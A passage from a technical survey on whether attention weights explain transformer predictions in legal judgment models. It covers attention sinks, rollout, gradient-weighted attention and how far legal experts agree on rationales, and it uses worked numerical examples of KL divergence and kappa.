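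| Token | Weight | f(x) | Length of f(x) | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator marker | 0.70 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "the" | 0.20 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| "beaten" | 0.10 | (0, 4) | 4.0 | 0.40 |

The head's output is (0.13, 0.48), and most of it comes from "beaten", the token with the smallest weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia sequences. BERT adds a separator marker after each passage, and many heads give it a very large weight. For separators, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of the vector it multiplies was −0.69, so large weights tended to fall on short vectors and add little. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06. Correcting for vector length therefore matters most for markers and punctuation, though lengths also vary among ordinary words and tend to be smaller for frequent ones.

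In a German-to-English translation model, norm-weighted attention also matched human word alignments better than raw weights did, which is evidence of plausibility. The measure is still limited on faithfulness because it uses a vector's length and ignores its direction, so it cannot show whether a token counted for or against the prediction, or whether later layers used what the token added.

### Attention sinks

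BERT's separators are an early example of attention sinks, tokens with little meaning that receive a large share of the attention weight. In language models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token, often a marker that opens every input. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt fell on this marker in Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. The share of heads whose average weight on the marker exceeded 0.8 was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter version, 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the largest.

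A large weight on the first token often means that the head is doing almost nothing. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head places its weight on the first token, a marker that opens the text, and the marker's short value vector leaves the other tokens' vectors nearly unchanged.

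Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep deep models from mixing tokens so much that their vectors become too similar. When they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further through Gemma 7B if they had removed the opening marker. They consider sinks necessary for learning from long texts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, disagree, reporting that training choices can suppress sinks without harming language modelling. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, found that the sink arises from the structure of left-to-right attention and does not depend on the first token's meaning. In their training runs, models whose sinks formed earlier performed better.

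Whichever account is right, the weight on a sink does not measure the relevance of the word there. Deleting the sink from a heatmap and rescaling the other weights makes the heatmap easier to read, but if the sink held 80% of the weight, the remaining 20% now looks like all of it. Some sinks may also carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent evidence that sinks in models that process images and text carry global information that influences the output.

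### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, addressed the mixing of words by tracing attention back through the layers to the input. They first average the heads in each layer. Because a layer adds its attention output to the vector already at each position, they then give half the weight to that earlier vector:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

W is the layer's table of attention weights, and I is the identity matrix, which connects each token only to itself. Attention rollout multiplies the adjusted matrices from each layer, so the result for two layers is A₂A₁.

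Suppose a marker token is followed by "was" and "beaten". In layer 1, "was" draws only on "beaten", while the other two tokens draw only on themselves. In layer 2, the marker has a weight of 0.8 on "was" and 0.2 on "beaten", so a raw heatmap of the last layer would highlight "was". The first four rows of the table show adjusted weights.

| | Marker | "was" | "beaten" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, row for the marker | 1 | 0 | 0 |
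| A₁, row for "was" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A₁, row for "beaten" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A₂, row for the marker | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Rollout for the marker | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Flow for the marker | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Rollout gives "beaten" a total of 0.3, which is 0.4 × 0.5 through "was" plus 0.1 × 1 directly. "Beaten" now ranks above "was" because much of what the marker took from "was" had come from "beaten".

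Attention flow treats the same weights as pipe capacities and computes the most that could flow from the marker back to each input token. The route to "beaten" through "was" has pipes of 0.4 and 0.5, so it can carry at most 0.4. The direct route carries another 0.1. The method calculates each token's flow separately, so the flows need not sum to 1.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. The rank correlation with the effect of blanking out each word was 0.29 for raw last-layer weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. They also tested DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that more closely resembles the models used in legal work, comparing the methods with gradients on sentences from film reviews. The improvement there was much smaller, with correlations of 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for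 rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Rollout ignores the lengths of the value vectors and the other computations in each layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of the routes that attention provides, not of how the model's vectors change. Rollout also gives the same map whichever class the model predicts, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. Like a single pooling distribution, it therefore cannot separate the facts behind the model's predictions for different Convention articles.

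Rollout has done poorly in large language models. *AtMan* (2023) reports an average precision of 23.1 for rollout on a question-answering dataset, against 73.7 for its own method, which alters attention and measures the effect. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on Llama 3.1 8B by removing the tokens each method ranked highest, and then by keeping only those tokens. The table shows each method's combined score on the two tests, where higher is better.

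| Method | Factual completion | Question answering | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Average of all attention weights | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Jantsch and colleagues' own method | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Plain averaging beat rollout in every comparison, and rollout did worse than chance on factual completion. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that rollout and flow favour early tokens in left-to-right models unless researchers correct for this, which may partly explain the result. The test also favoured plain averaging because it removed only ordinary tokens, so large weights on an opening marker did not lower the method's score.

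### Does the highlighted passage support the prediction?

Like raw weights, norm-weighted attention and rollout cannot mark a passage that counts against the prediction. Gradient-weighted attention can. It multiplies each weight by the effect that a small increase in that weight would have on the model's score f for the predicted class:

gᵢ = αᵢ × ∂f/∂αᵢ

In the three-chunk version of the 1961 appeal, the chunk vectors were (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 2), with weights of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Suppose the score for "reject" is the second number of the document vector minus the first. The family history contributes 0.090 × (−2) = −0.180, the discussion of Hindu law contributes −0.245, and the conclusion contributes +1.330, which add up to a score of 0.905. An ordinary heatmap would colour all three chunks as reasons for "reject", although two of them lowered the score.

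Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this kind of error occurs in explanations. They removed or masked the item with the largest explanation weight, ignoring its sign. The model's confidence in its original prediction should then fall if the weight was positive and rise if it was negative. Any mismatch counts as a violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing the item, since any one way can produce an unnatural input.

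The table gives the share of cases with a violation. Yelp contains reviews of restaurants and other businesses, AG News contains news stories, and VQA contains questions about images.

| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

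In nearly a third of the Yelp reviews, the word with the highest attention weight made the model less confident in its prediction. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the weights' lack of a sign to show whether a word raises or lowers confidence. But using only the size of the gradient, which also gives all-positive weights, sharply reduced the number of these cases. The gradient must therefore also help to pick a better top word.

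Norm-weighted attention and raw attention were among the worst methods in this test. Standard removal tests had not revealed the problem. Raw attention scored well on them in two of the image models, despite a violation rate of about 40%.

The study's text models were LSTMs and convolutional networks. Its only transformers answered questions about images, and their violation rate for gradient-weighted attention was 14 percentage points higher than that of the simpler models. Violations also became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers. The 2% violation rate on Yelp is therefore probably too low an estimate for a legal model built on BERT. The test also checks only the top item, so a method can pass it and still rank the remaining words badly.

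Researchers have since adapted gradient-weighted attention to models that generate text, as in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026). This requires repeating the calculation for each generated token.

### Finding the heads that matter

Averaging attention weights across all heads assumes that the heads are equally informative. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows the weights of three heads in the language model Phi-3.5-mini as it answers a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head gives high weights to the field-goal distances in the text, while the other two give them to seemingly unrelated words.

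Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head. During training, it removes random parts of many texts and records how the probability of the model's answer changes. It then fits one coefficient per head, so that a weighted sum of the heads' attention predicts those changes:

score(s) = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ × Attnₗₕ(s)

Here, s is a passage, Attnₗₕ(s) is the attention it receives from head h in layer l, and θₗₕ is that head's coefficient. For a new text, AT2 needs only the attention weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found it about as accurate as repeating the passage removals for every text, and several times faster. Plain averaging was accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others, so the good result on Llama 3.1 8B may not hold for other models.

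Comparisons with gradients vary too. In *ICE* (2026), gradients were clearly more faithful than attention for one model on French text, but attention was slightly ahead for another on German text. The results also depended on how the researchers removed words. Differences shrank on long texts, from 11.8% on single sentences to under 2.1% on full film reviews, which suggests that such tests may not separate methods well on court judgments.

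*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* argues for testing attention heads directly. In the simplest test, a researcher sets one head's output to zero, runs the model on a test set and measures how much accuracy drops. Testing every head in BERT-base this way takes 144 runs. The review cites Michel and colleagues (2019), who found that most of BERT's heads contributed little and that the heads with the highest weights were not always the most important. It also cites Voita and colleagues (2019), who found that heads with high weights on adjacent words were among the least important, while some heads with lower weights were essential for rare words.

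Intervention can mislead as well. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, and both will look unimportant. Setting a head's output to zero may also give later layers an input unlike any they received in training, so some researchers substitute the head's average output. A head's importance across a test set does not show which words in a particular judgment mattered.

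### Chunk weights in a legal model

In a hierarchical model such as Paul and Goyal's for Indian appeals, non-identifiability is less of a problem at the pooling step than inside BERT, because 128 chunk vectors with several hundred numbers each can all be linearly independent. Different chunk weights can still lead to the same decision, as in the 2019 experiments.

The chunk weight multiplies the whole chunk vector, so it is the same for all 128 tokens in the chunk. If a chunk contains a procedural date, a statute and the sentence that settles the appeal, the weight does not show which of them the model used. The weight can also reflect neighbouring chunks, because the LSTM has already added information from them to the chunk vector.

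A developer could try to produce a word-level heatmap by multiplying each chunk's weight by BERT's self-attention weights within that chunk. This would require choosing among the 144 heads. The heatmap would also inherit the problems of their weights, which apply to vectors that already mix information from different words, are large on separator tokens and, in a full chunk of 128 tokens, are not identifiable, meaning that different weights can produce the same output. Saliency methods avoid these steps because a gradient can pass from the prediction back through the pooling layer, the LSTM and BERT to each word.

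## What do legal experts mark as important, and how much do they agree with each other?

Any comparison of a model's highlights with expert rationales depends on how the experts marked the cases. There are two more sets of expert markings besides the Indian and ECtHR collections described earlier. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, had two experts mark another 40 ECtHR cases word by word. Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, collected markings for 108 cases from Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. The instructions differ so much across these collections that a lawyer who followed each of them faithfully could mark different passages of the same case.

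| Set | Who marked | What they read | What they marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILDC-expert | A law professor and students, five in all | The judgment without its final decision | Sentences that explain the outcome they predicted |
| ECtHR gold rationales | One lawyer | The facts | Paragraphs that clearly indicate an allegation |
| ECtHR silver rationales | Nobody (software collects references) | The court's reasoning | Factual paragraphs that the court cites |
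| ECtHR, two experts | Two human rights lawyers | The facts and the list of alleged articles | Words that make a finding of violation, or of no violation, more likely |
| Swiss set | Two law students and a lawyer | The whole judgment, including the outcome | Sentences or parts of sentences in the facts that support or oppose the outcome |

### The Indian judgments

Malik and colleagues gave all 56 documents to each of the five experts, who worked separately. The experts predicted each decision, marked the sentences that explained their prediction and could rank those sentences. Rank 1 was for sentences that lead directly to the decision, and rank 2 for sentences that contribute to it. Rank 3 was for signs that the court disagreed with a lower court, and rank 4 or below for essential facts that do not lead directly to the decision. Malik and colleagues had removed the judges' names because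 the experts said that a judge's identity can strongly indicate the outcome.

The experts predicted between 89% and 98% of the decisions correctly. Together they got 17 of 280 predictions wrong. Their predictions had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82, a measure of agreement among several people that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1.

Two of the errors were in the 1961 appeal about Raja Ajit Singh's estate. The appellants were contesting the son's right to take the widows' half, but Expert 4 read the court's statement of the main question, whether the son could take it, and assumed that they were arguing that he could. The court held that he could, so Expert 4 concluded that the appeal had succeeded. Expert 2 also predicted "accept", apparently after misreading the law and relying on a precedent that the court had not considered relevant. Two of the five sets of markings for this case therefore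 justify an outcome that the court rejected, although they may include some of the same passages as the other three.

The experts also disagreed about what a complete explanation includes. Experts 1, 3 and 4 marked both substantive points, such as which provisions applied, and procedural ones, such as a lower court's jurisdiction. Among themselves, they differed mainly over whether to include facts. Experts 2 and 5 often marked only the minimum that led to the judgment. The dataset keeps all five sets of markings, so Paul, Goyal and colleagues could compare their models with each expert separately.

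Larger Indian collections now exist. *Vichara* also uses PredEx, whose test set has expert explanations for 3,044 appeals from the Supreme Court and the high courts.

### One expert in Strasbourg, and the court's own references

Chalkidis and colleagues chose 50 cases, each with about 15 to 35 factual paragraphs, for the gold rationales. All have allegations under Articles 2, 3, 5 or 6, which cover the right to life, the prohibition of torture, and the rights to liberty and a fair trial. They picked these articles because applying them depends more on the facts than applying, for example, Article 10 on freedom of expression. These cases are therefore easier to explain from the facts than the court's cases in general.

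The expert read the facts, decided which of the four articles the applicant should have invoked, and marked the paragraphs that "clearly" indicate those allegations. These choices of articles matched the real allegations with a micro-F1 of 92.3, compared with 87.6 for the best model. In a few cases the expert added Article 3 or Article 5 although the applicant had not raised it. The expert explained that attorneys often advise against allegations they cannot prove, such as undocumented torture. Some gold paragraphs may therefore support a complaint that the applicant never made.

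In these 50 cases, the gold rationales cover 36% of the paragraphs on average and the silver ones 31%. The silver rationales miss some paragraphs that the expert marked and include others that the expert left out, such as a report that a national court did not accept the applicant's allegations. Chalkidis and colleagues suggest that silver rationales could still be used to rank systems, because their five methods ranked in the same order on both kinds. But three of the five scored within 0.1 points of each other on the silver rationales, so the matching order is weak evidence.

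### Two experts on the same facts

Xu and colleagues wanted a procedure closer to the court's own, in which the judges rule on each article the applicant alleges was violated. They therefore told the experts which articles these were, but not how the court had ruled. For each article, the experts predicted whether the court had found a violation and highlighted the text that supported their prediction. The 40 cases contain 76 pairs of a case and an alleged article.

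For the earlier gold rationales, the 2021 expert marked paragraphs that support an allegation, while Xu and colleagues' experts could also mark facts in the state's favour. Unlike the earlier ones, the newer markings are separate for each article, so they show which facts go with which complaint.

One expert had been a case lawyer at the ECtHR, and the other was a visiting professor who had trained there for three months. Both helped refine the guidelines by working through ten pilot cases. The guidelines cover details that could easily cause disagreement. If the facts repeat an event only to show that it happened regularly, the expert marks it once. If the number of events matters legally, as with repeated delays in an investigation, the expert marks every mention. The expert marks dates only when they affect the assessment, for instance when an arrest should have lasted no more than 24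 hours.

During the pilot, the experts noticed that some allegations were missing from the court's public database, HUDOC. Xu and colleagues checked all 50 sampled cases and found gaps in about a quarter. According to the experts, the database mainly records the principal allegation and leaves out subsidiary ones. The researchers rebuilt the lists of allegations from the judgments, but larger datasets that take their labels from HUDOC probably contain the same gaps.

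### Swiss markings made with the outcome in view

The Swiss annotators labelled each sentence, or part of a sentence, in the facts as supporting the judgment, opposing it or neutral. They labelled parts of sentences because one sentence can contain a point for each side. They also marked the lower court's name for a separate study of bias.

Before marking the facts, the annotators read the court's reasoning and ruling, whereas the models receive only the facts. Santosh and colleagues explain that whether a fact supports the outcome can depend on how the court interpreted it, and that full access keeps annotators who already know a case from having an advantage over those who do not. *From Occlusion to Transparency* (Baumgartner, 2022), the thesis behind the dataset, adds that the aim was to explain decisions, not to test whether people could predict them better than a model.

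The choice of cases probably makes this set easier than the court's ordinary work. Baumgartner preferred short statements of facts and cases that the model had predicted correctly. The annotators could also reject cases, and rejected three German ones, mostly because the facts had nothing to do with the decision. In one example, the court dismissed a case because the appellants had not argued their appeal adequately, which no highlight in the facts could have explained.

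All three annotators marked the German cases, but only one marked the French and Italian ones. After two rounds and a discussion, one expert compared the markings for each case and chose the most fitting version. Santosh and colleagues acknowledge that a single agreed answer may hide genuine differences between lawyers.

### How much the experts agree

Xu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

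κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of words that both experts marked or both left unmarked. pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each had marked as many words as they actually did, but at random.

Suppose a case has 1,000 words. Expert A marks 180 and Expert B marks 140, including 60 that A also marked. Neither marks 740 of the words, so they agree on 800 and pₒ is 0.80. Chance alone would give 0.18 × 0.14 + 0.82 × 0.86 = 0.73, so kappa is only 0.26. Other common measures give different values for the same markings.

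| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice for each word | (60 + 740) / 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Overlap-Min | shared words / shorter selection | 0.43 |
| Overlap-Max | shared words / longer selection | 0.33 |
| Cohen's kappa | as above | 0.26 |
| Jaccard similarity | shared words / all words marked by either | 0.23 |

The example is close to what Xu and colleagues found. Their average kappa was 0.24. Scores for individual pairs ranged from −0.03, slightly worse than chance, to 0.56, and only 13 of the 76 pairs scored above 0.4. The first expert marked an average of 485 words per pair, and the second marked 373.

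Malik and colleagues reported several overlap measures for the Indian experts, and the highest value was an Overlap-Min of 0.91 between Experts 2 and 4. Expert 2 often marked the bare minimum and Expert 4 marked much more broadly, so the score probably means that most of Expert 2's short selection fell inside Expert 4's longer one, not that the two agreed almost perfectly.

The Swiss scores appear much higher than those for the ECtHR. Jaccard similarity between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.82, and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order, ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. These figures come only from the first round on the German cases, since the French and Italian cases had a single annotator. They also combine all the labels, including the name of the lower court, which is easy to find. Agreement on passages that oppose the judgment was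 noticeably lower.

Other differences make the Swiss and ECtHR scores hard to compare. The German-language Swiss statements of facts average about 324 tokens, against 2,764 words in Xu and colleagues' cases, so the Swiss annotators had far less text to choose from. They had also read the court's reasoning, which would have directed them to the same facts. Kappa compares labels item by item, and Xu and colleagues' word-level scores show that it can work for such markings. Baumgartner rejected it, mistakenly reasoning that it compares only how many sentences each person gives a label. Overlap-Min and Overlap-Max also differ between studies. Baumgartner calculated them from the longest shared sequence, while Malik and colleagues used all the shared text.

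*PROSLEX* (2026), a dataset for predicting which sections of the Indian Penal Code apply to a case, still uses an overlap score, ROUGE-L, to measure agreement between its two legal experts.

Measured agreement also depends on the size of the unit of text. If two experts mark different halves of the same paragraph, they agree completely when compared by paragraph but not at all when compared by word. Xu and colleagues therefore warn that comparisons by paragraph may overestimate how well models match experts.

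### Why lawyers mark different passages

To find out why their experts disagreed, Xu and colleagues combined earlier classifications of disagreement into a taxonomy with two main branches, the data and the annotator. They then chose measurable signs of some causes and checked whether kappa differed between pairs with and without each sign.

| Cause | What it means for ECtHR cases | Sign | Effect on agreement |
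|---|---|---|---|
| Data: genuine ambiguity | The Convention's abstract wording allows several legal arguments | Judges split their vote | Higher (0.34 against 0.22) |
| | | Court lists it as a key case | No clear difference |
| Data: how the text came about | Court staff summarise the facts, sometimes repetitively or unclearly | Number of paragraphs | Lower in longer cases (r = −0.27) |
| Data: missing context | The expert lacks details of the allegation | Allegation missing from HUDOC | Lower |
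| | | Allegation under Article 6 | Lower |
| Annotator: subjectivity | Opinions, training and knowledge of the case differ | Different predictions | Higher, but see below |
| | | Different familiarity with the case | No clear difference |
| Annotator: noise | Careless marking or problems with the software | None | |
| Annotator: change over time | Case law or a person's own judgement changes | None | |

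Missing context had the clearest effect on agreement. Average kappa was 0.15 or less for allegations missing from HUDOC and for those under Article 6. In each comparison, it was at least 0.26 for the other allegations. Article 6 has many parts, and experts cannot tell which one is at issue if they know only that the applicant invoked the article. The experts also said they needed to know whether an allegation was the main one or a subsidiary one. More precise instructions could probably remove some of this disagreement.

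The result for split votes was the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that questions which once divided the judges may have become settled law by the time the experts read the cases. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

It is also unclear whether experts who predict the same outcome agree more on which passages matter. Xu and colleagues report that the experts' markings agreed more when their predictions differed, and explain that lawyers can pick the same facts and interpret them differently. However, they say that pairs with the same prediction were coded 1, and kappa was higher for pairs coded 1 (0.34 against 0.23). If this description is right, the finding is reversed, and experts who agreed on the outcome agreed more on the passages.

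The 76 pairs come from only 40 cases and two people. Several pairs share the same text, so they are not independent, although the statistical tests require independence. Case length alone accounts for only about 7% of the variation in kappa (a correlation of −0.27).

### What does a marked passage record?

A marked passage could show what decided the case, what a lawyer would cite, or what the court chose to write, and the datasets mix these in different proportions. Silver rationales are closest to what the court chose to write, because they consist of the facts it cited. The Indian markings are also close to this, since the experts could mark the judges' own arguments. Both ECtHR expert sets are closer to what a lawyer would cite.

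The Swiss annotators already knew the outcome when they marked which facts justified it, and this can change how a passage is labeled. Suppose the facts of a benefits appeal include a doctor's report that the appellant cannot work. A lawyer reading only the facts might consider this the strongest point for the appellant. If the court dismissed the appeal because it trusted another doctor, the Swiss annotator would label the same report as opposing the judgment. A model that relied on the report to predict "approved" would have used a legally relevant fact, even though its prediction was wrong.

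None of the sets directly records what decided a case. A written judgment gives only the reasons the judges chose to publish, so experts cannot mark influences that the text leaves out. For example, the Indian experts believed that a judge's identity can indicate the outcome, but the marked sentences would not show this.

The selection of facts in an ECtHR judgment may also reflect what the court considered relevant. Xu and colleagues remind annotators in their guidelines that the court's staff have already trimmed the facts and that the final version follows an exchange between the applicant and the government.

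Markings also leave out the reasoning that connects a fact to an outcome. Two experts may highlight the same sentence for different reasons and still be scored as agreeing. Xu and colleagues suggest that written explanations could help.

### What disagreement means for a model's score

When experts disagree, no model can match all of them perfectly. In the 1,000-word example, a model could copy Expert A, highlight only the 60 words that both experts marked, or highlight all 260 words that either marked.

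| Model's highlights | Kappa with A | Kappa with B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Expert A | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Only the shared words | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| All words marked by either | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Each of these selections scores above 0.26 on average, so agreement between the experts is not a strict upper limit on a model's score. But all three require knowledge of the experts' markings. A third lawyer working independently would probably agree with A and B about as much as they agree with each other, so their kappa is a reasonable estimate of human performance. The 50 ECtHR cases with gold rationales have no such estimate because only one expert marked them. A low score there could mean that the model chose poor evidence, or that a second lawyer would also have scored low.

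Xu and colleagues tested six models against their two experts. The models were BERT and two versions pre-trained on legal text, each in two designs. The fact-only design receives the facts and the list of alleged articles, and the article-aware design also receives the text of the article in question. They identified the important words with integrated gradients, a saliency method that adds up each word's effect on the output as the input changes step by step from a blank baseline to the real text. They then applied a threshold to mark each word as highlighted or not.

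| Model design | Kappa with first expert | Kappa with second expert | Micro-F1 for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-only, three models | 0.11–0.12 | 0.09 | 65.5–66.0 |
| Article-aware, three models | 0.12 | 0.09–0.10 | 74.4–74.6 |

All six models agreed with the experts less than half as well as the experts agreed with each other, which was itself a modest kappa of 0.24. Adding the text of the article improved the models' predictions by more than eight points but hardly changed their agreement with the experts. Xu and colleagues concluded that the models "might be right for the wrong reasons". The differences in kappa between the models were at most 0.006 for either expert, far smaller than the standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04, so they do not show that any model matched the experts better than the others.

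The models pool words and blocks of text with attention weights, but Xu and colleagues compared only the integrated gradients with the experts' markings, so these scores do not measure attention. The scores could be low because the models relied on different words from the lawyers, or because integrated gradients misidentified the words the models relied on.

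## How is attention compared with expert markings?

Paul and Goyal compared expert markings with the attention weights themselves for the 56 judgments in ILDC-expert. Their model gives one weight to each chunk of text, but the experts marked stretches of characters, so the researchers first converted both into the same form.

### Turning weights and markings into distributions

The comparison uses the same chunks as the prediction, up to 128 chunks from the end of the judgment, each 128 tokens long. The model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, determines where each chunk starts. The judgments in ILDC-expert average about 2,900 tokens, or roughly 23 chunks, so the 128-chunk limit removes text only from unusually long judgments.

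The model's distribution, p, is the pooling attention over these chunks. It comes from the LSTM-and-attention layer above BERT, not from BERT's own self-attention. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) instead compares human markings with self-attention weights from the opening marker token to the other tokens.

Paul and Goyal compute the expert's distribution, q, by finding the tokens inside the marked characters, counting them in each chunk, and dividing each count by the document's total. As an invented example, suppose an expert marked 100 tokens in a four-chunk judgment, 60 in the second chunk and 40 in the fourth. Then q = (0, 0.6, 0, 0.4). Suppose the model's attention is p = (0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3).

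The shares in q measure how much text the expert marked, not how important it was. A marked 80-token quotation from a statute counts four times as much as a decisive 20-token sentence. The Indian experts could rank their marked sentences by importance, but this calculation does not use the ranks.

For each judgment, Paul and Goyal calculate the KL divergence between the two distributions, then average the results over the 56 documents. They do this separately for each of the five experts, so each model gets five scores. A lower score means a closer match. The hate speech paper instead merges its annotators' token markings, counting a token as marked if at least half of the annotators chose it. With five lawyers, that rule would drop any passage that only two considered decisive.

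### The order of the two distributions

With the expert's distribution first, the formula is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

A chunk without marked tokens adds nothing to this sum.

| Chunk | Marked tokens | q | p | q × ln(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.115 |

The total is about 0.22 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, or 0.32 bits with base-2 logarithms. Uniform attention, which gives each chunk a weight of 0.25, scores 0.71 nats, so the model's attention is much closer to this expert's markings.

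In the opposite order, KL(p ‖ q), the first chunk contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0), which is infinite. Softmax gives every chunk some weight, so a single unmarked chunk makes the whole score infinite. Researchers can avoid this by smoothing, or adding a small number to every expert share and rescaling the shares to sum to 1, but the result then depends heavily on the number they add.

| Added to each expert share | KL(p ‖ q), model's attention | KL(p ‖ q), uniform attention |
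|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 1.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.75 | 2.43 |
| 0.000001 | 2.13 | 5.88 |

When the added number is small, making it ten times smaller raises the model's score by about 0.46, which is the weight on unmarked chunks (0.2) multiplied by ln 10. With very light smoothing, the score therefore depends mostly on how much attention falls outside the markings, rather than on how the model divides attention among the marked chunks.

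Paul and Goyal do not state the order, the base of the logarithm or any smoothing. Their averages are finite, so they probably put the expert first, smoothed the shares or left out the chunks with zeros. They give no unit for their scores, which lie between about 40 and 55. With the expert first, uniform attention over 128 chunks scores at most ln 128, or 4.85 nats, so a raw score of 40 would be far worse than uniform attention. The scores are probably multiplied by 100, like the percentages elsewhere in the paper.

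The name "KL divergence" can be ambiguous. Researchers who predict where people look in photographs have used it for at least two different calculations, according to *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014). One compares the predicted map with the map of where people looked. The other compares the predicted values at places where people looked with those at places where they did not, and it can give identical scores to very different maps. *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (2019) makes its calculation clear by giving the formula, which puts the human distribution first and spreads it evenly over the marked tokens. The paper uses the divergence during training to bring the model's attention closer to the markings.

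### Concentrated attention and chunk boundaries

Putting the expert first keeps the score finite, but it penalizes some mismatches far more than others. Suppose a second model has attention weights of (0.01, 0.96, 0.01, 0.02). It places 98% of its attention on the marked chunks and ranks them in the expert's order, yet it scores 0.92, worse than uniform attention. The score is high mainly because the fourth chunk has 40% of the marked tokens but only 2% of the attention. A model can therefore improve its score by spreading its attention more evenly, without getting better at finding the marked passages.

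In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) measured a similar effect with photographs. They took the true map of where people looked and set a random quarter of its above-average points to zero. The KL divergence from the original map rose from 0 to 2.55, worse than the 2.09 for a map that gives every point the same value. Correlation with the original map fell only from 1 to 0.85.

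Merging chunks can lower the KL divergence but never raise it, so large chunks can make a model look closer to the expert than it is. Merging the four chunks in the example into two makes both distributions (0.6, 0.4), and the divergence falls from 0.22 to 0.

Paul and Goyal use chunks of the same length for every model, but the boundaries depend on the tokenizer. LEGAL-BERT and InLegalBERT share a vocabulary, so they receive identical chunks. The researchers also trained a model from scratch with a vocabulary built from Indian legal text, so its chunks start and end at different words. The different boundaries may explain part of any gap between its score and InLegalBERT's.

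### Other measures on the same example

Precision at k is the share of the k highest-scoring passages that the expert marked. In the example, k is 2 because two chunks, 2 and 4, contain marked tokens. The model gives these chunks its two highest weights, so its precision is 1.

Chalkidis and colleagues set k to the number of paragraphs in each case's gold rationale and average the results over all cases, which gives mean R-precision. They preferred it to F1 because their methods selected different numbers of paragraphs, which affects F1. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) use the same approach in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, under the name precision@Oracle. They start from scores for individual tokens, so a long paragraph can get a high total from many small scores. To correct for length, they add up the squared token scores in each paragraph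 and divide by the square root of its number of tokens.

Fixing k in this way makes it easier to compare cases with short and long rationales, but it gives the model information that a real user would not have. The comparison therefore tests whether the model can find the right passages when their number is given, but not whether it would highlight the right amount of text. It also treats a chunk with one marked token the same as a chunk the expert marked in full.

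Rank correlation compares the whole order of the chunks. Kendall's τ-b, which adjusts for ties, is 1 in the example because the weights and the expert's shares put the chunks in the same order. It is less suitable for long judgments, because all unmarked chunks tie at zero in the expert's distribution while the model gives each a slightly different weight. If an expert marked different amounts of text in 4 of 23 chunks, τ-b could not exceed 0.57 even if the model ranked those four first and in the right order.

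Measuring token overlap requires deciding which tokens count as highlighted by the model. If every token in the two highest-weighted chunks counts, the highlighted text has 256 tokens, including all 100 that the expert marked, and the Jaccard similarity is 100 / 256 = 0.39. No other selection of whole chunks gives a higher similarity in this example, so a low overlap may mean only that the chunks are longer than the expert's passages.

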